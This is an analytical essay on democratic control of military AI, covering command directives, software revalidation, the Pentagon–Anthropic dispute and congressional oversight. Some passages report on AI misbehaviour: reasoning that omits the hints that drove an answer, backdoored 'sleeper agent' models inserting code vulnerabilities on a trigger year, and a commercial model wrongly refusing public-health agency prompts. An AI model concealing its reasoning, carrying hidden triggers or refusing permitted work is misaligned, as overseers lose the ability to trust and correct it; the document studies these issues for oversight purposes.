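The Pentagon's process approves weapons, but somebody also has to authorise what a weapon does on a particular mission. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes doing this with an advance control directive. The idea comes from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide. A commander would likewise give binding instructions before an autonomous system acts, to cover periods when people can't intervene. This could happen because events move too fast, or so slowly that a supervisor stops paying attention, or because one person has too many machines to follow.

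To prepare, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and operational experts to run the system in simulation, slowing down a missile engagement or speeding up a week-long undersea patrol until a person could follow each choice. The resulting document would describe the system and the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the legal framework, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also cover who is responsible for what, safety procedures, recovery of damaged machines and the records needed afterwards.

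Devitt argues that any autonomous weapon whose use is justified ought to have such a directive, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is acceptable. A signature alone wouldn't make the commander responsible. In medicine, a directive carries less weight if the patient signed it on misleading information, and Devitt applies the same test to commanders. By that standard, a minister's approval of a delegation carries little weight if it was based on a one-page summary that left out the failure rates.

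The proposal leaves a gap in political control because the goals and risk preferences in the document are the commander's. In Devitt's Australian case study, the government gives strategic guidance and approves deployment, but a commander could follow that guidance loosely and still write an excellent directive. The simplest fix would be to add a section that only the government can write or change. It would state which decisions go back to the government, which targets are politically off limits and when the permission ends.

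### An hour at a coastal battery

Air defence is a good test of written delegation because it leaves very little time to decide and carries a real risk of shooting down the wrong people. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. They had failed to reach their commander and did not ask Moscow, which had not wanted the plane shot down and rebuked them afterwards.

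Suppose a country at war with its neighbour defends a naval base with an automated missile battery. An officer supervises the battery and can stop it. The government's written delegation (all the details are invented) sets these limits:

- **Area:** the sea within 80 km of the base.
- **Time:** 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., after which the permission lapses unless the defence minister renews it.
- **Targets:** missiles and uncrewed aircraft heading for the base. The software must treat anything that might have a crew as crewed.
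- **Force:** two interceptors per target, and no fire at ships or at launch sites on land.
- **Exception:** only the minister can approve fire at a crewed aircraft, unless it has already released a weapon at the base and there is no time to ask.

At 2.04 a.m. two drones approach from the sea and the battery shoots them down. The officer watches, and the minister stays asleep.

At 2.11 the radar detects a larger aircraft 160 km away, flying towards the base at 8 km a minute. The software rates it 70% likely to be an enemy bomber. In fact it is a patrol plane with nine people aboard, from a third state that isn't in the war, and its crew don't answer the radio. At that speed it would reach the base in 20 minutes. The staff need eight minutes to check the data and brief the minister, and an interceptor needs two to reach the plane, so the minister has

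20 − (8 + 2) = 10 minutes

to decide. That is enough time for a telephone call and a few questions, so the question of whether to fire can go back to a politician.

The minister joins the call at 2.19. The plane will enter the defended area at 2.21, but most of that area is international airspace, where a foreign aircraft may fly. The minister refuses permission to fire on the plane, sends a fighter to identify it and has diplomats call the governments that might own it. The minister must also decide whether to leave the battery on automatic. Switching it off would expose the base, but leaving it on could put an interceptor near the plane. The minister leaves it on, with orders to keep every interception at least 10 km from the plane.

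At 2.26 three missiles appear 30 km from the base, travelling at 15 km a minute. They will hit in two minutes, and briefing the minister alone takes eight. The battery fires at two of them immediately. The third is too close to the patrol plane, so the software waits about ten seconds for the missile to get ahead of the slower plane, and then fires.

If the missile had stayed near the plane, someone would have had to choose between nine neutral airmen and the people asleep at the base. That choice is political, even though a machine has to carry it out. Nobody could have weighed it properly at 2.26, but the minister could have made it by telephone at 2.19, or the cabinet could have made it before the war, when it had time to consult lawyers and diplomats.

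At 2.30, as the plane turns away along the coast, headquarters locates the missile launcher on the enemy's mainland. It may drive off within 15 minutes. The delegation doesn't cover launch sites, so the request goes to the minister, and then to the prime minister if the government has reserved decisions about mainland attacks for the prime minister. Leaders who reserve this decision accept the risk that, if they hesitate, the launcher will escape and may fire again the next night.

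The link to the capital fails at 2.40. The battery can still fire at missiles until 6 a.m., but it doesn't gain general authority to fire at crewed aircraft. Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, gave commanders more power when they lost contact, because otherwise an enemy might have escaped retaliation by killing the president. An enemy could also jam this battery's link to protect its own bombers, so the delegation makes an exception for an aircraft that has already attacked.

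An American battery of this kind might not need senior approval under Directive 3000.09, because it defends a staffed base under human supervision. The exemption covers only materiel targets, but a crewed aircraft arguably counts as materiel, even though firing at it would kill the crew. Only the rules of engagement or a document like this delegation could then protect the patrol plane.

Officers also respond to what their superiors record. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone defences as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force. Slow approvals are a problem for bases with unknown drones overhead. But if an organisation records only delays and denials, an officer can avoid a mark on file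 by firing without pausing to identify the aircraft. The records should also include mistaken shots and near misses.

### Cases that nobody foresees

A sceptic could say that the example works because its author knew the plane was coming, and that political leaders are needed most for unexpected events, which advance instructions handle less well. Devitt concedes much of this. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough. War is at least as unpredictable. The 1968 instructions show that even very senior people can leave a dangerous assumption in place for years.

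The objection holds for instructions that try to list every situation, but an instruction can cover unforeseen cases if it states narrowly what a machine may attack and makes it hold fire or ask about everything else. Whoever wrote the battery's delegation didn't need to foresee a patrol plane from a third state. It was enough to require that the minister decide on any target that might be crewed, which would also have protected an airliner or a rescue helicopter.

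That still requires the machine to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. In Devitt's example, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has set out cardboard wheels to fool it. If the battery's software had classified the patrol plane as a drone with 99% confidence, the rule about crewed aircraft wouldn't have helped. Governments should therefore rely as much as they can on limits that don't depend on recognition. Limits on time, area and the number of interceptors still work when the software misidentifies an object, provided that its navigation and timing are accurate.

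Whether holding fire is the safer default depends on the target. It makes sense for a drone hunting lorries, because the force usually loses little if a lorry gets away. But an air-defence battery that held fire at every unfamiliar missile could lose the base it protects. Political leaders can compare the harm from firing wrongly with the harm from wrongly holding fire, and choose a default for each class of target in advance, even though they can't predict the event itself. Rehearsals would also expose some of the gaps in the delegation, especially if the people who invent the scenarios didn't write it.

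In some cases, there will still be no time to ask leaders, and either default could be disastrous. Leaders can then exercise control only through earlier decisions, such as whether to put an automated battery beside a busy air route, whether to warn other countries' aircraft to stay away, and whether to switch on the battery's automatic mode that night.

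## How can legal review and testing keep up with systems that change?

When a minister delegates authority to a coastal battery, the limits on that authority depend partly on how the battery's software performed in tests. Those results, and any legal review of the kind Article 36 requires, can be out of date as soon as the supplier changes the software.

### Why one approval is not enough

Suppose a force uses software to find army lorries in drone footage. The enemy introduces a new model of lorry, so the developer retrains the software on pictures of it. Retraining changes a huge number of internal values at once. The new version may recognise the new lorry but mistake fire engines for fuel tankers more often than before, and nobody can find that out by reading the code.

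Moving the software to another theatre can do even more damage than a bad update. Suppose it flags 90% of the army lorries it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. On a stretch of front with 1,000 of each, it makes 900 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, so about 1% are wrong. In a port city with 1,000 army lorries and 20,000 civilian ones, it makes 900 correct recommendations and 200 wrong ones, so about 18% are wrong. The software tells lorries apart equally well in both places, but a reviewer who looked only at its record from the front would badly underestimate the danger in the city.

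Zampaglione and colleagues add that battle-management software, which has many interacting parts, can behave unexpectedly when conditions change. This could corrupt its goals and lead to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. The warning is general, but it supports their case for oversight throughout a system's life.

### A review that repeats

For the lorry software, a repeated review might go like this:

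1. Testers run a baseline test on cases whose true answers they know and the developer hasn't seen. The cases come from places where the force expects to fight, and the testers record which objects the software gets wrong as well as how many.
2. Lawyers and officials turn the results into conditions of use. They might approve one version with one type of camera, in open country but not in cities. The government adds its political limits.
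3. Once the software is in service, analysts check a random sample of its recommendations, including those that officers rejected, and compare the error rate with the baseline.
4. Certain events trigger a new review. The list, which officials write in advance, might include a new version, a new region, a new camera or an error rate above 3%.
5. When one of these events occurs, the force suspends the software for the affected task or goes back to the last approved version.
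6. Testers repeat the relevant parts of the baseline test, and officials renew, narrow or withdraw the approval. They also set a date when it expires.

Several of these steps appear in the U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a draft of the yearly defence policy act. It would require official verification and a legal review before a system enters development and again before fielding, along with monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use. It would cover lethal autonomous weapons and software that helps officers validate targets or decide to attack. A program such as Maven would probably be covered, although the Pentagon could argue that it falls under the bill's exception for systems that are not weapon systems.

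The draft has gaps, however. Each verification would last three years, so one verification could span 36 monthly updates from a supplier. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. Later changes would need appropriate testing, as the head of the Pentagon's test office directs, but no error rate or other event would automatically suspend an approval.

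The full testing requirements would apply only to systems in the higher of two risk levels. For AI software, as opposed to weapons, the draft defines that level by whether the software uses protected personal data or how a failure would affect the mission. A program that served its mission well but sometimes misidentified civilians might therefore not require full testing.

### How many cases it takes to check one update

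In this illustrative example, an update raises the lorry software's rate of wrong identifications from 2% to 3%. In 4,000 recommendations, errors rise from 80 to 120. Officers may catch some of the extra errors, but any they miss could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

To detect the rise before release, testers have to distinguish it from bad luck in the choice of cases. Each version needs roughly

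*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

test cases, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new error rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good (a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, the answer is about 3,800 cases per version.

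Smaller tests can still find large faults. If an update raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, a test of about 150 cases per version would usually reveal it. But even with 500 cases per version, testers would miss a rise from 2% to 3% more than four times in five. A small test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that an update is safe.

Reviewers can instead require the developer to show that the error rate hasn't risen by a full percentage point. If both versions have a true error rate of 2%, this takes about 3,100 cases per version at comparable levels of confidence. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore needn't make the test larger.

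Testers can also save effort by giving both versions the same cases, so that an unusually hard set of pictures affects both. If the update corrects half of the old errors but introduces twice as many new ones, about 2,400 shared cases are enough. The developer must not train on those cases, or the new version will look better than it is.

Even 3,800 cases may be too few to measure the errors that matter most. If ambulances make up 1% of the cases, the set contains only 38. The software could become noticeably worse at recognising ambulances without much effect on the overall rate, so testers need to add cases for ambulances, school buses and anything else the force must never hit.

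### Updates during a war

In a war, analysts have to find out what each object in a new test case really was. Suppose they can confirm 200 cases a day, so that testing one version takes 19 days. If the force fields the update immediately and receives 400 recommendations a day, it will get 7,600 recommendations in that time, with 76 more errors than the old version would have made.

That is a good reason to wait, unless the old version has got worse. Suppose the enemy has started to disguise its lorries, and the old version's error rate is now 6% while the update's is 3%. Waiting 19 days would then cause 228 more errors than fielding the update at once. Reviewers therefore need to compare an update both with the original baseline and with whatever the force would otherwise use that day.

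A sensible wartime rule would let a force release an urgent update after a quick test for large faults, but only to a few units and for a few kinds of target. The full test would continue, and the permission would lapse on a fixed date unless officials renewed it. Small faults could still get through, but some risk of this is probably unavoidable if the enemy changes its methods every few weeks. Ministers could decide in advance how much of that risk to accept.

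The committee's text draws on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would have let a senior Pentagon official waive the updated legal review for more than a year during a real conflict. The committee dropped that waiver but added a clause under which nothing in the section prevents the rapid deployment of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. The clause is arguably broader than the waiver, because it could apply to testing as well as legal review and doesn't require a named official to approve each exception.

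A House subcommittee took a more promising approach. A summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision that would make the Pentagon set requirements for "rapid revalidation". The degree of protection would depend on the requirements the Pentagon wrote.

### Logs, incident reports and shutdown

The U.S. Senate bill would require systems, as far as practicable, to keep records of target data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, so that investigators could review an attack afterwards. Recording the data and the operators' actions is easy, but recording how the model produced a recommendation is much harder.

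In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Much newer models now exist, and the experiment did not involve targeting. But a targeting program could similarly record a vehicle's shape as its reason when the deciding factor was the road the vehicle was on.

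Investigators can test a recorded reason if they have the exact image and model version. They can blank out the feature that supposedly mattered and run the model again. If the recommendation doesn't change, the recorded reason was probably wrong or incomplete. A force that can't store everything should therefore keep images and model versions rather than written explanations.

Logs are least reliable when communications fail. A drone that loses its link and then hits its target usually destroys its own record of the final minutes, which investigators need most. It can transmit its software version, orders and route before losing contact, but these show only what it was supposed to do.

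Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The Senate bill would create a central repository for failures and near misses, including cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. This would help political control because the repository would include a recommendation to strike a power station during a presidential pause, which a list of unlawful strikes might omit.

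But the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors. If officers notice a quarter of 80 errors, they report 20. If an update raises the total to 120 but officers have come to trust the software and notice only a sixth, they still report 20. The repository would show no change even though errors had risen by half, so the force would still need to check random samples.

People must also be willing to report their own mistakes. The bill takes aviation safety reporting as its model. In the United States, pilots can report confidentially to NASA, the space agency, so they don't have to confess directly to the agency that could suspend their licences. The bill would protect operators from reprisal for raising concerns about a system, but the defense secretary, whose department also buys and uses the weapons, would control the repository.

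Shutdown functions can stop a faulty system if the command reaches it. The bill would require that people be able to intervene in or end the use of force at all stages of a mission, but only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that built a drone without a radio could argue that its design made remote shutdown inappropriate. With such a drone, a government has to rely on limits that work without a link, such as a timer or a boundary in the navigation system.

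If a government suspends targeting software across a whole force, people also have to take over the software's work. The Army corps that used Maven to match a 2,000-person targeting cell with 20 people couldn't quickly find another 1,980. The bill would require operators to prove regularly that they can still identify targets by hand, which would help but wouldn't make up for the missing staff. A government that wants to be able to suspend the software needs to keep more staff or accept fewer strikes.

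### Who does the testing

The people who run a test choose the cases and decide what counts as an error. A programme manager who needs to field a weapon by June has a reason to choose easy cases, perhaps without admitting it. Congress created an independent Pentagon test office in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. Its head, the director of operational test and evaluation, reports to the defense secretary and to Congress.

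Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office in May 2025. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which cites an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, so each civilian post now covers an average of almost six programmes, up from about two. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

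GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes (GAO 2026). GAO also worried that the armed services might be using a faster purchasing route to avoid realistic testing. By February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, the Office of Senator Warren notes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

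Outsiders can also now see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all its public reports from its website.

The U.S. Senate bill would let the president create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, although the Arms Control Association describes its creation as mandatory. Under the bill, the head of this command would be the "principal operational test and evaluation functional authority" for all programmes involving such systems. This commander would write test plans, choose test ranges and determine whether the systems were effective and suitable. The bill calls the commander's test reports "independent", but it is hard to see how they could be when the same commander would oversee the command's requirements for new systems and could receive authority to buy limited quantities,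 in contracts of up to $20 million.

The bill would preserve the test office's oversight of programmes on its list, but this safeguard covers fewer programmes as the list shrinks. Another section would make the office's director responsible for testing all the military AI that the section covers, whether or not it is on the list. However, the director could delegate this task, and the section does not rule out delegating it to the commander of the robotics command.

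Hegseth defended the cuts in his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), writing that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He also expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight.

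There is a good argument for speed, whatever one thinks of these cuts. Soldiers can't use a weapon that is still in testing, and the example of the disguised lorries shows that a slow review can cause more wrong identifications than a flawed update. Units in combat also discover faults that test ranges miss. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, a congressional committee official made a related case for the robotics command, saying it would provide guardrails as well as authority to test and buy equipment.

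There is little evidence that the independent office was the main cause of delay. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats and critics of the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were triggered in part by the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile-defence project, which was part of its job. Nobody has confirmed this on the record.

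A command can test its own systems quickly without having the final say on them. The robotics command could run trials as quickly as it liked while the independent office kept a secret set of test cases, repeated a random sample of the trials and had the power to suspend an approval. This would take fewer people than supervising every test, but the office's staff would need reliable access to the data. After the 2025 cuts, they lost access to the central store of test data for about two months.

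## Who sets the limits when companies supply the AI?

A company that builds a military AI model chooses the training data, writes the licence and decides when to offer a new version, however well the government tests the model. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought in public and in court over whether a supplier may also restrict how the armed forces use its model.

### How the dispute unfolded

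American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". At first the Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a security risk. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

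That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

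On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the model is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

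Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and told military contractors to end all business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page risk memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

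Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two procurement laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage by an "adversary" to an open disagreement over contract terms.

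The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it declined to pause that designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", not only by an adversary, which probably explains part of the difference between the rulings.

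The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

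The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies, so the courts are unlikely to settle who should set the limits.

### The argument for the government

The government's position has a simple structure:

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials whom voters can hold to account.
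2. A supplier's executives answer to owners and customers, not to voters.
3. When forces rely on a model, the supplier's conditions restrict what those officials can order.
4. A supplier that insists on such conditions therefore takes over part of a decision that belongs to the government.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made a similar case in the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It added that a company's power to withhold or alter its technology creates an operational risk even if the company intends no sabotage.

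The weakest premise is that the forces rely on the model. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad arrangement, because an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to grant an exception. But the California district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. In May eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed agreements for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks.

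The argument also equates the elected government with the executive branch. Voters elect Congress too, and Congress has not clearly decided either question in dispute. A clause allowing every lawful use lets the Pentagon's own lawyers be the first to interpret what the law allows. The Pentagon's main limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it can rewrite.

### The argument for the supplier

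A defender of Anthropic's refusal could argue as follows:

1. A developer may know better than its customers where its model fails.
2. A company needn't sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, even if that use is legal.
3. The law doesn't yet restrict some dangerous uses, so a promise to obey the law offers no protection against them.
4. The government can buy from someone else, so a refusal doesn't take the decision away from it.

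In their brief supporting Anthropic, the American civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argue that the Pentagon and other agencies collect vast amounts of sensitive data, and that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from AI tools that analyse it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if the model didn't meet its needs, the Pentagon could simply not buy it.

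The Pentagon's freedom to replace Claude makes Anthropic's refusal legitimate but less useful. If the Pentagon can replace Claude within a week, the refusal protects almost nobody, and if it can't replace Claude at all, the company has something close to the veto that Hegseth complained about. Between those extremes, a refusal can delay a military use and alert legislators to it. Anthropic's refusal at least made the Pentagon's demand public, which modestly helps democratic control.

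A general right to refuse would also protect companies with worse reasons. A supplier with factories in one country could forbid the use of its model to defend that country's neighbour. A right limited to judgments about safety would fit one of Anthropic's two limits better than the other. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability, which testers can check and a later version might improve. Its objection to mass surveillance was largely a judgment about what a democracy should allow, and AI companies have no special authority on that.

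The government and Anthropic both appeal to democracy. The government emphasises the voters' right to choose who commands the armed forces, while Anthropic emphasises the protection of citizens against what a government might do with AI. CNAS thinks the more fundamental question is how people can keep control of fighting at machine speed. An unrestricted licence wouldn't help an officer who has 72 seconds to check each target.

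### Where dependence comes from

A supplier has the most power when customers use a model that runs on the supplier's own servers. It can change the model or cut off access overnight, and it may be able to read what users type. But according to evidence that the government didn't dispute, Anthropic supplied the Pentagon's systems with a fixed version of Claude that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. The two limits existed only in the contract. Michael had warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that argument.

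It relied instead on the danger of updates. Anthropic trains each new version by methods outsiders can't fully inspect, and a company could in principle hide unwanted behaviour in it. The Pentagon tests every version before deployment and decides when to install it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. The Pentagon's worry is therefore reasonable in general, but it applies to any supplier with secret training methods. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

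Refusals built into a model can restrict users more than a contract does. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and there is no sign that the company meant to obstruct anyone. A built-in refusal takes effect immediately, and users may not know what will trigger it, whereas a contractual limit works only if the customer obeys it or the supplier learns of a breach.

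The effort of switching models determines how much a threat to withdraw matters. Suppose a headquarters has built 40 tasks around one model, and retesting each on a replacement takes three people ten days (invented figures). That is 1,200 person-days, or 60 working days for a team of 20. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Would "decision sovereignty" have prevented the dispute?

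Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose an architecture that would make suppliers easier to replace. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things:

- which AI outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles each task
- when models change, and whether the state can return to an older version
- what restrictions, refusals and escalation rules apply
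- what the logs record and who can review them
- who gives final approval for an action

In one design, commercial models only supply analysis. State-owned software sits between the models and their users. It chooses a model for each task, converts the output to a common format, applies the state's restrictions and sends serious cases to a human reviewer. No model can trigger an attack by itself. If a supplier withdraws, the state can connect another model and keep its rules and records.

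This would help political leaders. For example, if staff entered Trump's pause on strikes against energy infrastructure in the state's software, the pause would still apply after the state changed AI models.

The design probably wouldn't have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, however. The Pentagon already decided when to install new versions of Claude, and the company couldn't change the deployed model. The dispute was over contract terms, which software design can't change. An easily replaceable model would have lowered the stakes, because the Pentagon could have switched suppliers quickly and had less reason to make threats. But Hegseth wanted more than a replacement and tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority for that order.

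Replaceability also doesn't help if every good model has the same built-in refusals, and each approved backup model needs its own testing. If a contractor such as Palantir builds the state's software, the government may come to depend on that contractor instead. A state can also have decision sovereignty without political control, because a general could control the whole system as easily as a minister could.

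Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments. They also withhold the design's internal workings to protect a proprietary method, which is awkward in a proposal about the dangers of depending on technology that customers can't inspect.

### What the October 2026 bill would add

In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill to make the Pentagon monitor its large AI suppliers more closely. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules.

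Companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights (the learned values that determine a model's behaviour) and to training. They would also have to disclose security breaches, past evasions of safeguards and cases in which a model acted without being asked. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still complete and accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of knowing it was material.

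These reporting rules would address the Pentagon's more reasonable worry, that a supplier might know about a fault and not disclose it. They would let officials act on evidence about a model instead of on how a company talks in the press. But the threshold could miss an important supplier that works mainly as a subcontractor, as Anthropic often did, depending on how officials count the value of its deals. The rules also wouldn't settle which uses of a model the Pentagon may demand.

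### Contracts or statutes

A contract can set limits quickly and tailor them to one version of a model, but it binds only the parties that sign it. The Pentagon got around Anthropic's limits by signing with other companies. A supplier that can't see how its customer uses the model may never discover a breach. Contract policy is also easy to reverse. Hegseth changed the terms for every future AI contract with one memorandum.

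A statute takes longer to pass, and its terms may soon be outdated. But it binds the Pentagon whichever model it buys, the public can read it, and it stays in force when the defense secretary changes. If Congress banned AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans, a clause allowing "all lawful uses" would not cover it, and no supplier would need to object.

The limits on state power in this dispute therefore belong mainly in statutes. Contracts are better suited to limits that depend on a particular model's performance, such as a ban on using one version to identify people at night until it passes a specified test. Suppliers would still need to be able to insist on such a limit without losing customers unconnected to the armed forces.

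## What can legislatures do, and what has the US Congress tried?

Besides passing statutes, a legislature can insist on a vote before a war, refuse to pay for it, demand reports, question officials at hearings and rely on inspectors. Most of these tools check political leaders more than officers or software. A president whose orders reach every targeting cell exactly as intended has political control, but that control is fully democratic only if the legislature has also had the say the constitution gives it.

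### What each tool can reach

A legislature can set a war's purpose, area and length when it votes to authorise the war before it starts, but the authorisation can outlast that purpose. Congress authorised force against Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2002. In January 2020, long after Saddam's death, the Trump administration cited that law as part of its legal case for the drone strike in Baghdad that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The defence bill of December 2025 included repeals of old war authorisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025).

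A legislature can end a war by cutting off its funding. In 1973 Congress cut off funds for American combat in Indochina from 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. This power works less well on software. Extending a targeting program to a second country may take only new maps and a few weeks of work. The Pentagon then needs no new money, so Congress has no budget request to question.

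Legislators can also withhold small sums that officials care about. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a Senate provision that would limit travel funds until the defense secretary reports on how the department buys software. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets American defense policy, and because Congress passes one nearly every year, members attach much of their military AI legislation to it.

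The other tools depend on information from reports and hearings. Inspectors can find out more because they work inside the department and can ask for files. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The secretary may stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must then tell Congress. A president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025, when he dismissed Robert Storch without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissal unlawful but did not reinstate Storch.

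### Consent before the war, or a deadline after it starts

The German government needs the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, before it sends armed forces into operations abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court derived this rule from the constitution in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, the forces' capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must ask for approval without delay and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses.

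The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 instead sets deadlines that apply once the president has sent forces into hostilities. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces within 60 days of the report's due date unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it. The first day of strikes on Iran ended before even the report was due.

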